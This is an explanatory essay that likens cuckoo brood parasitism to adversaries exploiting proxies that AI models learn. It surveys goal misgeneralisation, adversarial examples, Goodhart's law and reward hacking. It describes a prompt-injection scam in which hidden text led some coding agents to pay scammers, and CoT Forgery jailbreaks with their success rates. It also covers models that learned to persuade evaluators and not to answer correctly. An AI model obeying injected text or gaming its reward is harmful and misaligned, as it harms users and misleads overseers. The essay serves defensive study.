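# How adversaries exploit the proxy goals a trained model has learned

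## Background: intended goals, learned cues and two kinds of deceiver

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples and rewards. The intended goal is whatever its designers want it to respond to or pursue, but the model receives only cues, which are observable features of its input. If a cue matched the intended goal throughout training, the model may learn to act on the cue. The cue, or a goal built on it, is then a learned proxy. This is often harmless, because the cue and the intended goal still match after training. An adversary is someone outside the model who chooses inputs to make it act against the intended goal. The proxy becomes a weakness when an adversary can produce the cue without the thing that normally comes with it. Animals have a similar weakness, which biologists have studied for much longer, above all in cuckoos and the birds that raise cuckoo chicks.

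A reed warbler carrying food puts it into the open mouths in its nest. This rule works well for warblers because those mouths usually belong to their own chicks. But warblers also feed a young common cuckoo that opens its mouth in the nest. The cuckoo chick throws the other eggs out of the nest and may grow several times larger than its foster parents, who keep feeding it (Preston, 2026, *These animal mothers expect other species to raise their young*). Even after the cuckoo has left the nest, passing birds of other species sometimes stop to put food in its bright red mouth.

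The AI case dates from 2026 and involves agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported on a web page that scammers had made to look like the documentation of a Python software library and pushed up the search rankings. They used parts of the page that human visitors never see to tell AI agents on coding tasks to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, with directions for paying the scammers' cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler, the security company that documented the scam, ran its own agent against the page with 26 different language models, and four of them made the payment.

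An agent that follows a library's documentation is normally doing what its user wants, just as a warbler that fills an open mouth is normally feeding its own chick. In both deceptions, an outsider supplied the trigger. Zscaler's own report, published under the same title, compares the trick with phishing, which uses fake messages to deceive people. The parallel with birds is imperfect because nobody designed the warbler. Natural selection shaped its rule, and the closest thing it has to an intended goal is raising its own offspring.

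### What training can and cannot settle

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. During training, an algorithm runs the function on some input, scores the output, slightly changes the numbers in a direction that should improve the score, and repeats this millions of times. When a model learns from examples, the score measures how close its output came to a given answer. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for how well an action turned out. In both cases, the same output gets the same score regardless of how the model produced it.

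*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs. Insects tend to sit on leaves, so the model may learn to associate foliage with insects, and then fail when an insect appears against another background. In the training photographs, detecting leaves scored nearly as well as detecting insects. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the general point that infinitely many functions can match a training set and still differ elsewhere.

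Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how far a cue must diverge from the goal before training discourages following the cue. Their example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a possible proxy for "go to the cheese". They call a maze non-distinguishing if every way of acting that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such mazes give no training signal against the proxy, however many are used.

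Including a few mazes that distinguish the two goals may not help much either. Scale the rewards so that the total score in any maze lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training mazes that distinguish the goals. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most 1 in each of these mazes and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some margin ε of the optimum, so if α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse counts as fully trained. In two of the three simulated environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, standard training kept producing agents that followed the proxy until about 10% of the training situations distinguished the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

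When a model keeps its skill in new situations but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, this is usually called goal misgeneralisation. A designer who suspects that a model has learned to head for the corner where the cheese was during training, rather than for the cheese itself, can test this by moving the cheese. Proxies nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because someone or something must first find the situations that expose them.

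Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider the limiting case in which no training situation separates the goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same ways of acting are best for both under every set of conditions used in training. They prove that, in such an environment, a training method with no preference among fully capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions. Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. If every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the data equally well. The two goals differ only on code whose faults the engineer would miss, which is the kind an adversary would write. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, imitating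 the engineer scores better than telling the truth, and every fully capable agent ends up imitating the engineer.

The proof for error-free labels shows only that a model may learn the wrong goal, and it assumes a training method that favours no candidate function over another. In real methods, the design of the network, the algorithm that adjusts it and the order of the data all make some functions more likely than others, which researchers call inductive bias. When the data are ambiguous, something other than the data determines which goal the model learns, so the ambiguity does not make the wrong goal likely in any particular case.

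Earlier training can influence which goal a model learns from data that fits more than one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a taste for affordable things or a taste for American things would explain these preferences. Beforehand, one copy had trained on documents that gave the first explanation and the other on documents that gave the second. After the cheese training, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Developers therefore have some influence over which lesson a model learns, at least in a toy case where they know both candidates in advance. For language models in general, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures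 via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) still finds no robust technique for ensuring that good behaviour in training carries over to deployment.

### How a language model receives its instructions

A language model continues a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of demonstrations of the behaviour they want, or comparisons in which people have marked the better of two answers. During fine-tuning, the model also learns refusal, which means declining requests that its developers consider harmful. The developers want refusal to depend on the harm a request could do, but they can only train the model on a finite set of requests, each with its own wording and tone. Refusal can therefore come to depend on a proxy,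 just as the recognition of insects can.

In use, a model receives everything as one stream of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, a web page it has just fetched and its own notes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers use special markers to divide this stream into roles. Each role labels the source of its text and carries a different degree of authority.

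| Role | What the text is | How the designers want the model to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Standing instructions from whoever deploys the model | Follow them, even over the user's wishes |
| User | Messages from the person using the model | Respond, within the limits the system text sets |
| Reasoning | The model's own working before it answers | Trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Tool output | Web pages, files and other outside material | Use it as information and never obey it |

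The tool role matters most for agents, which work in a loop. The model issues a command, such as a request to open a page or run a program, receives the result as tool output, and decides what to do next. Each turn of the loop can bring in text written by strangers, and the agent may be able to send files or spend money.

The markers are a firm boundary only if the model learns to respect them, and it learns from conversations in which the marker almost always matches the style of the text. Text marked as the user's reads like something a user would write, and text marked as reasoning reads like reasoning. A model could therefore satisfy its training by attending to either the markers or the style, the same ambiguity as in the mouse example. Ye and colleagues argue, from experiments on the internals of several models, that models often rely on the style.

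Two kinds of attack exploit this arrangement, and they differ in who deceives whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to do what its designers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material the model will read, and the model obeys it as if the user had written it. The user is often the victim, as with the fake software library. Security researchers often call this third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues also count jailbreaks as injection when the user's message imitates a more trusted role.

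An injection can look harmless. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes an experiment with an algebra quiz. Howard had added a problem that software could extract from the file but no reader could see on the page. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, each prepared an answer sheet. Both noticed that the document was odd, but they still solved the hidden problem, and did so correctly. A teacher who looked only at the printed page would not have known the problem was there. Outside experiments, researchers at Google and at the security company Forcepoint have found covert instructions to AI agents on live web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's team drew on an archive that takes in 2–3 billion pages a month.

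### Brood parasites and their hosts

A brood parasite leaves its young for another animal, the host, to raise. About 1% of bird species breed only by laying in the nests of other species, and Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, count seven separate evolutionary origins of the habit in birds. These birds include many cuckoos, the cowbirds of the Americas, the honeyguides, several African finches and one duck. Some fish and insects are also brood parasites.

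The female common cuckoo looks like a sparrowhawk, which may keep smaller birds at a distance while she inspects their nests. She needs a nest that already holds eggs, so that her chick will develop alongside the others. When the owners are away, she flies in, swallows one or more of their eggs, lays her own in their place and leaves within seconds. Her chick hatches slightly before its nestmates. Still blind, it gets each remaining egg onto its back and heaves it over the edge, and it does the same to any chicks that have already hatched. Preston notes that the host parents do not interfere even when they are close by. They then give the cuckoo all their attention until it can fly. It later migrates to Africa without ever having met its own parents.

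Hosts of cuckoos typically raise none of their own young from a parasitised nest, according to *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*, and they also spend time on the cuckoo chick that they could have spent on another breeding attempt. A cowbird chick, by contrast, grows up beside its foster siblings and can even benefit from them, because parents bring more food to a fuller nest and the cowbird takes most of it. Its hosts may save part of their brood, so they have less to gain from a demanding defence.

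A host can resist when the adult parasite approaches, when the foreign egg is in the nest, or after the chick has hatched. The earlier it succeeds, the less it loses. Many hosts attack adult cuckoos or stay on the nest to block them. Hosts that detect a strange egg may throw it out, bury it in the nest lining or abandon the nest. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* describes recognising and rejecting eggs as the most widespread and effective defence. The African cuckoo loses more than 90% of its eggs to rejection.

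Hosts accept parasitic chicks much more readily than parasitic eggs. Some hosts desert or evict the chicks, but many birds that would throw out a slightly odd egg will feed an enormous and quite different chick for weeks. Preston says the reasons are unknown. Feeney and colleagues discuss one proposed explanation, that learning to recognise chicks is risky because a parent that learned from a first brood consisting of a single cuckoo would later reject its own young.

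Biologists value these birds for studying deception partly because so much of it is observable in one small nest. Researchers can measure an egg's colour and pattern, estimate how it looks to a bird, add a foreign egg to see whether the owner removes it, and count the young that survive. Measurement matters because people are poor judges of what a bird sees. In one study of the red-chested cuckoo, human observers missed aspects of the match between parasite and host eggs that an instrument detected.

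An improvement in either the parasite or the host favours an improvement in the other. Biologists call this an arms race, and because parasitism has evolved seven times in birds, researchers can compare several of them. Certain lineages of the greater honeyguide have exploited their hosts for about three million years. Common cuckoos began to parasitise azure-winged magpies much more recently, and the magpies were rejecting eggs less than 20 years later. Genetic change is unlikely to explain such a fast response, and researchers have proposed that the magpies learned to reject the eggs.

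## When a learned proxy can be exploited

A learned proxy can be exploited if and only if four conditions hold: the animal or model relies on a cue, an outsider can set that cue, the cue can appear without the thing that normally comes with it, and the outsider can discover the cue and gain by using it. All four hold when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo and when a coding agent pays for a fake licence key.

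### What happens when a condition fails

An attacker can't exploit a cue that the model ignores, however well that cue predicted success in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent in mazes where it earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that neither object matched the original target in both colour and shape. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. An attacker who tried to lure this agent with a red line would usually fail, even though shape had predicted the reward as well as colour during training.

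The outsider must also be able to set the cue. Suppose a bank's model treats an old account as a sign that a payment is legitimate. This cue will sometimes mislead the model, since long-standing customers commit fraud too, but a fraudster can't make a new account old. If old accounts are for sale, however, the fraudster can exploit the cue by buying one.

Sometimes an adversary can produce the cue a model relies on only by producing the thing the cue stands for. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes a network that Madry and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits, including digits that an attacking algorithm had altered. When they attacked the trained network, small changes to the digits no longer had much effect. The larger changes that worked included removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and removing the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. These attacks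 hardly fooled the network, because they worked largely by changing which digit a person would see. The network remained vulnerable to some other kinds of attack.

An adversary must find a weakness before exploiting it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes how researchers found one in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, by training an opponent against it. The opponent needed less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. The essay links the risk of exploitation to the attacker's ability, information and incentive. An attacker's information may range from a general idea of how the target works, to the ability to query it, to full access to its internals. The fake documentation page shows the role of incentive, since its hidden text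 earned money only because some coding agents were able to pay.

### Useful cues and robust cues

A mathematical version of these conditions comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight alterations, often invisible to people, that make a model answer wrongly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. The right answer y is either +1 or −1. After rescaling f so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, they call it useful if, for some ρ greater than 0,

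E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over ordinary data. A useful feature therefore tends to have the same sign as the right answer. Now let Δ(x) be the set of changes that an adversary may make to x. The feature is robustly useful if, for some γ greater than 0,

E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all δ in Δ(x)] ≥ γ

A robustly useful feature still points to the right answer, on average, after the adversary has made the most damaging change allowed. An exploitable cue is a feature that is useful but not robust. Robustness depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes, so a cue may be safe against one adversary and unsafe against another with more access. Ordinary training reduces average error on ordinary data, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that it makes no distinction between robust and non-robust features.

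Attacks that exploit a model's proxy may barely lower its average accuracy. In an invented example, an office uses a model to decide which invoices to pay, and the model checks only whether the layout matches the supplier's earlier invoices. It decides correctly on 95% of ordinary invoices. Out of 10,000 invoices, 100 are forgeries with a copied layout. The model is right about 9,405 of the 9,900 ordinary invoices but pays all 100 forgeries, so its accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.05%. If the correct decision y and the model's decision f(x) are each +1 for "pay" and −1 for "reject", the average of y · f(x) is 0.90 on ordinary invoices and −1 on forged ones.

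Suppose the model could instead check each invoice against the office's own purchase records, which forgers cannot alter, and that this gives the right decision for 90% of both forged and genuine invoices. If 1% of invoices are forged, a developer who compares average accuracy will prefer the layout cue, which is right 94.05% of the time. Checking the records is more accurate only when forgeries exceed about 5.3% of invoices. But if paying a forged invoice costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, mistakes made with the layout cue cost more than five times as much in total as those made with the records, even when only 1% of invoices are forged.

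### Adversarial Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which pursuing a proxy can destroy its statistical relationship with the goal. Three of them can happen without an adversary. Choosing cases with a high proxy score also selects for errors in that score, and it may lead to extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Acting on the proxy may also break the causal link that made it informative. In the fourth, adversarial variant, an agent with different goals causes the breakdown.

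One of their simple models has a regulator, who selects cases by a proxy, and an agent, who knows which proxy the regulator uses. Write G for a goal and M for a measure, with R for the regulator and A for the agent:

M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A · X

Here X is the part of the regulator's proxy that is unrelated to the regulator's goal. The agent moves first and favours cases where M_A is high, such as those where X is large and the agent's own goal G_A is well served. The regulator then picks cases with a high M_R, which tend to have a high X, and so ends up serving the agent. If X averages zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A across all possible cases, and the correlation becomes positive only among the cases the regulator selects.

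The fake software library fits this model. A search engine is supposed to find helpful pages, but some tricks, which are X in the model, can raise a page's ranking without making it more helpful. The scammers put their payment instructions on a page that had plenty of X, and the search engine delivered it to agents looking for help. The model explains how this kind of exploit works but does not predict how often it will happen. A later attempt at a general theory, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases but notes that they did not fully formalise the problem.

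### Related failures

Goal misgeneralisation can happen without an adversary. Langosco and colleagues adapted the video game CoinRun and rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An adversary who knew that the agent's proxy goal was to reach the end of the level could use it to keep the agent away from coins.

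Without an adversary, the harm depends on how often following the cue fails to achieve the goal. An adversary can deliberately produce a rare case and repeat it, so one such case may be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term only when the model has the abilities it would need to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, but an adversary can also exploit a model that lacks those abilities. The FAR.AI essay attributes many weaknesses of current systems to incompetence, and notes that KataGo misjudges positions that require careful counting.

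In reward hacking, the model itself exploits the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which developers cannot measure directly, from the proxy reward they use in training. A model hacks its reward when training shifts it towards outputs that score highly on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The report classes this as a badly specified goal, distinct from goal misgeneralisation, which Wang and colleagues list among the terms closely related to reward hacking.

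Whether a case counts as reward hacking or exploitation by an outsider depends partly on which model is being considered. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use its scores to train a second model. If people tended to rate longer answers higher, the reward model may have learned length as a proxy, and the second model can raise its score by writing longer answers. If we consider the reward model as the target, all four conditions hold, with the second model in the adversary's role. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) nevertheless classes the answer-length case as causal Goodhart, because making answers longer does not make them better. It reserves "adversarial Goodhart" for a model in training that actively manipulates its proxy, which the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term more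 broadly, to cover any agent whose goals differ from the regulator's.

A planted backdoor also lets an outsider control a model through a cue, but the outsider creates the weakness by tampering with the model or its training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger the attacker chooses. The trigger need not have been connected with the intended goal in the designers' own data, and the attacker does not have to search for it. Developers can prevent the attack by controlling who has access to the data and the model, but that would not help with a proxy the model learned from data no one had tampered with.

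A model can be misused even when it has not learned a faulty proxy. A fraudster who asks a translation model to translate a letter gets an accurate translation, which is what the designers wanted the model to produce. Misuse is harder to distinguish from exploiting a faulty proxy when designers want a model to avoid harm in general. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who supplies harmful text and asks a language model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but they argue that such a trivial attack reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

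### Why exploitable cues exist

Researchers disagree about what adversarial examples reveal. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the right answer. In their best-known experiment, they took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, altered each picture slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. A network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when every picture of one class received the same wrong label. Normal training gives 95.3% and guessing 10%. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried information that also holds for unaltered photographs.

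Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some attacks may have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate attacks that manipulate predictive patterns from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. They train four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. An altered picture that also fools these networks probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that fools only the original probably exploits a bug. They found that many successful attacks using very small alterations exploit bugs, while stronger attacks mostly exploit patterns. Attacks that exploit bugs were also easier to undo. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the right answer for about 86% of the pictures that did not fool other networks, compared with about 5% for ordinary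 attacks.

An adversary can find a weakness more easily if it comes from a pattern in the data than if it is a bug in one network. They can use their own network to develop an attack that exploits the pattern, and expect it to work on other networks. They need access to the target itself to exploit a bug.

Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from how networks store information. A network represents each feature as a direction in a space of internal activity. If it stores more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, which keeps this interference small, but an adversary can activate many at once so that it adds up. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference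 Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using small networks where they could control the degree of superposition. Attacks found by a search algorithm closely matched those their theory predicted, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, though vulnerability can also arise without it.

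Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks, they showed that more superposition brings more vulnerability and that training on attacked inputs reduces superposition. They had no way to vary superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so there they tested only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of superposition. They also suggest that the alterations to the mislabelled photographs might consist of many useful features that interfere with one another. A network could then learn from the alterations even if superposition made the attack possible, so the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues cannot show which of the two explanations is correct.

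A network can confidently assign a class to far more images than a person would. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently put in that class varied in about 3,060, and many of them look like noise to a person. Such a set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so any picture is close to one that the network would call, for example, a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attacks better, though even the most robust had sets far larger than the set of images a person would assign to the class. This correlation fits their explanation that larger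 sets make networks easier to attack, but they demonstrated that effect only in a simplified mathematical model.

If the problem is too little data or too small a network, more data and a larger network should fix it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* traces this view to a 2018 exchange between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, and that training on attacked inputs would probably work with enough of both. Yudkowsky expected that a powerful adversary could still find flaws after any realistic increase in computing power.

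*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how scale affects robustness, from 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks made visible changes, such as laying geometric masks over a picture, but people could still recognise the objects. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of about 13.4. The larger models also tended to have more data, so these trends do not fully separate the two effects. If the data trend held, the attack success rate would reach zero only at around 4 × 10^17 images. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset and narrowly beat models trained on roughly 155 times as much data.

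Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changes what people see in the image, so the original label is no longer correct, as when the loop of a 9 is removed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. In a small test with people, roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

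These explanations can all be partly true, since a network may learn real but fragile patterns, store them so that they interfere with one another, and have blind spots of its own. Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers can define Δ precisely, for example by limiting how much each pixel may change. Rando and colleagues point out that someone attacking a language model can usually send any text, and that the developers' aims are often too vague to express as a formula. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites conflicting findings on how size affects robustness and describes the question as unresolved for language models too.

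### Whether a model that follows a proxy has a goal

A game-playing system that always runs to the right might be trying to reach the end of the level, or it might just have learned to press "right" whenever the screen looks a certain way. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations for such behaviour. The system could be an "agent", which is a policy that pursues some reward, or a "device", which is a policy that has not been optimised for any reward. They say it has a goal if its behaviour is more probable for an agent than for a device. The answer depends on which rewards and devices the researcher considers and how likely each seems beforehand. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) concluded that no one could yet show conclusively that a system in such experiments had learned a goal.

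Psychologists have a more direct test, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal or person to perform an action for some outcome and then make the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action then stops, whereas a habit continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. After training, the experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

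Suppose an agent has learned that one command fetches a weather report and another fetches an exchange rate, and that each goes with a particular style of request. The experimenter makes weather reports worthless and then sends a request in the style that used to call for one. If the agent still fetches the report, it may be responding to the style out of habit, or it may have only a weak record of which command brings which outcome, which the experimenter needs to test separately. If the agent stops, this is better evidence that it is acting on the report's value when nobody has told it that the reports are worthless, because a system that only matches patterns could treat the announcement as another cue. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* also cautions that an agent could solve tasks this simple in many ways. A stronger test would also block the usual route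 to an outcome that still has value and see whether the agent finds another route.

The four conditions for exploitation apply whatever the test result, but the possible harm differs. If a cue triggers a fixed response, an adversary who fakes the cue gets that response. If the cue has become part of an agent's goal, the agent may also plan and overcome obstacles to reach the fake cue, without the adversary having to work out how.

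## Evidence that language models rely on cues outsiders can fake

Anyone can imitate the style of a role, but the developer's software adds the role markers. To find out which a model relies on, researchers have to test it on text whose style suggests one role and whose markers indicate another.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues used role probes, which are small classifiers that predict each token's role from the numbers a network computes for that token at a middle layer. In real conversations, user messages differ from tool output in both marker and style, so a probe trained on them could learn either. Ye and colleagues instead made five copies of each of 250 passages of general text and wrapped each copy in the markers of a different role: system, user, reasoning, tool output or the model's final answer. Because the words were identical in all five copies, the probe could learn only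 the effect of the markers.

For every token, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the user role's probability Userness and the reasoning role's probability CoTness, after "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning. They first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. Deleting all the markers should have made it collapse, but only lowered it to 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning's CoTness was 85% and its Userness was only 2%. Since the probe had learned from markers alone, the style of the reasoning must shift the network's activity in the same direction as the markers do.

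They then tested four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on 200 conversations containing messages from real users. Under the correct markers, these messages had a Userness of 84% to nearly 100%. Under tool markers, where an injected command would reach an agent, their Userness was still 76% to 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

### From role confusion to successful attacks

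Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. Attackers can benefit from imitating a model's reasoning because the model is supposed to act on its own conclusions without arguing them again. Their attack, CoT Forgery, adds a passage to a harmful request that imitates the model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. They tested it on six OpenAI models with a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate was above 80% for three of the models and between 17% and 52% for the other three, all in the GPT-5 family.

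Two variations help explain why the attack worked. In one, the forged passages gave plainly irrelevant reasons for complying, such as the time of day, and succeeded about as often as those with plausible reasons (60% against 63%). The attack therefore doesn't seem to depend on persuading the model. In the other, a second language model rephrased each forgery, keeping the argument but removing the words and syntax typical of the target model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a later essay by the same authors (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), reports that replacing even a single two-word phrase lowered success by 19%.

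In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rephrasing the forgeries reduced their average to 29%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries contain the style's typical markers more densely than real reasoning does. Biologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the real thing.

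Most injections into agents imitate a user rather than the model's reasoning. Users have no single writing style, so for these attacks Ye and colleagues varied the text around the command. They wrote 212 templates, some of which attributed the command to a user, some to a tool, and some to no source. The command was always to send a file of secrets to an outside server. In each of 1,000 trials, they placed the command in one of the templates, hid the result in a web page that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and measured the Userness of the command alone. Templates that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

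Userness predicted attack success even when Ye and colleagues held the stated role constant in a logistic regression, a statistical model of the odds of success. They controlled for the role because templates that mention a user might make better attacks for reasons unrelated to the internal measure. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so an increase of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601).

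### Shortcuts in learning roles

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model learns to identify roles by the wrong cue. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user message could be read in two ways. In one example, the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The right output is "hypothetical", because the user's text is material for the task rather than a question to answer. The training data contained no attacks, so the model could not do well by memorising what attacks look like. They then tested the model with four sets of attacks on a simulated password check. It responded correctly to between 0% and 10% of the attacks before fine-tuning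 and between 33% and 90% afterwards.

When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's outputs hardly changed, even though it had seemed to be getting better at telling roles apart. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected this and raised the scores to between 72% and 96%.

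The retrained model had another shortcut, which relied on the main instruction being at the very beginning of the system message, as it was in all the examples. When Wang and colleagues put a few harmless general sentences before the instruction, the model often followed the user's text instead, and accuracy on a simplified attack fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less damage after the instruction. To isolate the effect of distance, they inserted empty tokens in one test and changed only the position numbers the network uses to track word order in another. Both changes made the model less likely to follow the instruction. An attacker usually can't write the start of the input, but a developer who opens with a long preamble creates the same weakness.

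The role probes give similar evidence. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that the probes assigned unmarked text at the start close to a 100% probability of being system text, but assigned about 5% to a correctly marked system message placed 100 tokens later.

Adding examples against each shortcut removes only the shortcuts that researchers have found. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to strengthen a cue that always separates the roles. They left a gap of several hundred in the position numbers between the end of the system message and the start of the user's, and fine-tuned the model with this numbering. The software assigns the numbers, so an outsider can't imitate them by choosing different words. With the original training data, correct responses to one set of attacks that try to extract the system message rose from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in a second model, Gemma-2-9B.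 On attacks that try to force the password check to grant access, scores rose only from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma, and Llama did slightly worse on another set. Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by a percentage point or two. The experiment also has only two roles, and the user never has the right to give instructions, whereas an assistant that must obey its users can't treat everything they write as data.

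Models trained to follow roles also respond to an instruction's position. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied their position and role but not their wording. Among replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy labelled as the operator's over a conflicting instruction less often at the start of the system message than at the start of a user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. For gpt-oss, the equivalent of the system message was the developer message. The model still followed the policy there in most conflicts when it acted, so the role does have some effect in that family.

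A claim of authority can also change a model's answer when no instruction is involved. Laddha and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and Chopra in which notes from a supposedly verified source endorsed wrong answers to trivia questions. In seven of eight models, the notes overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right.

### Judges and reward models

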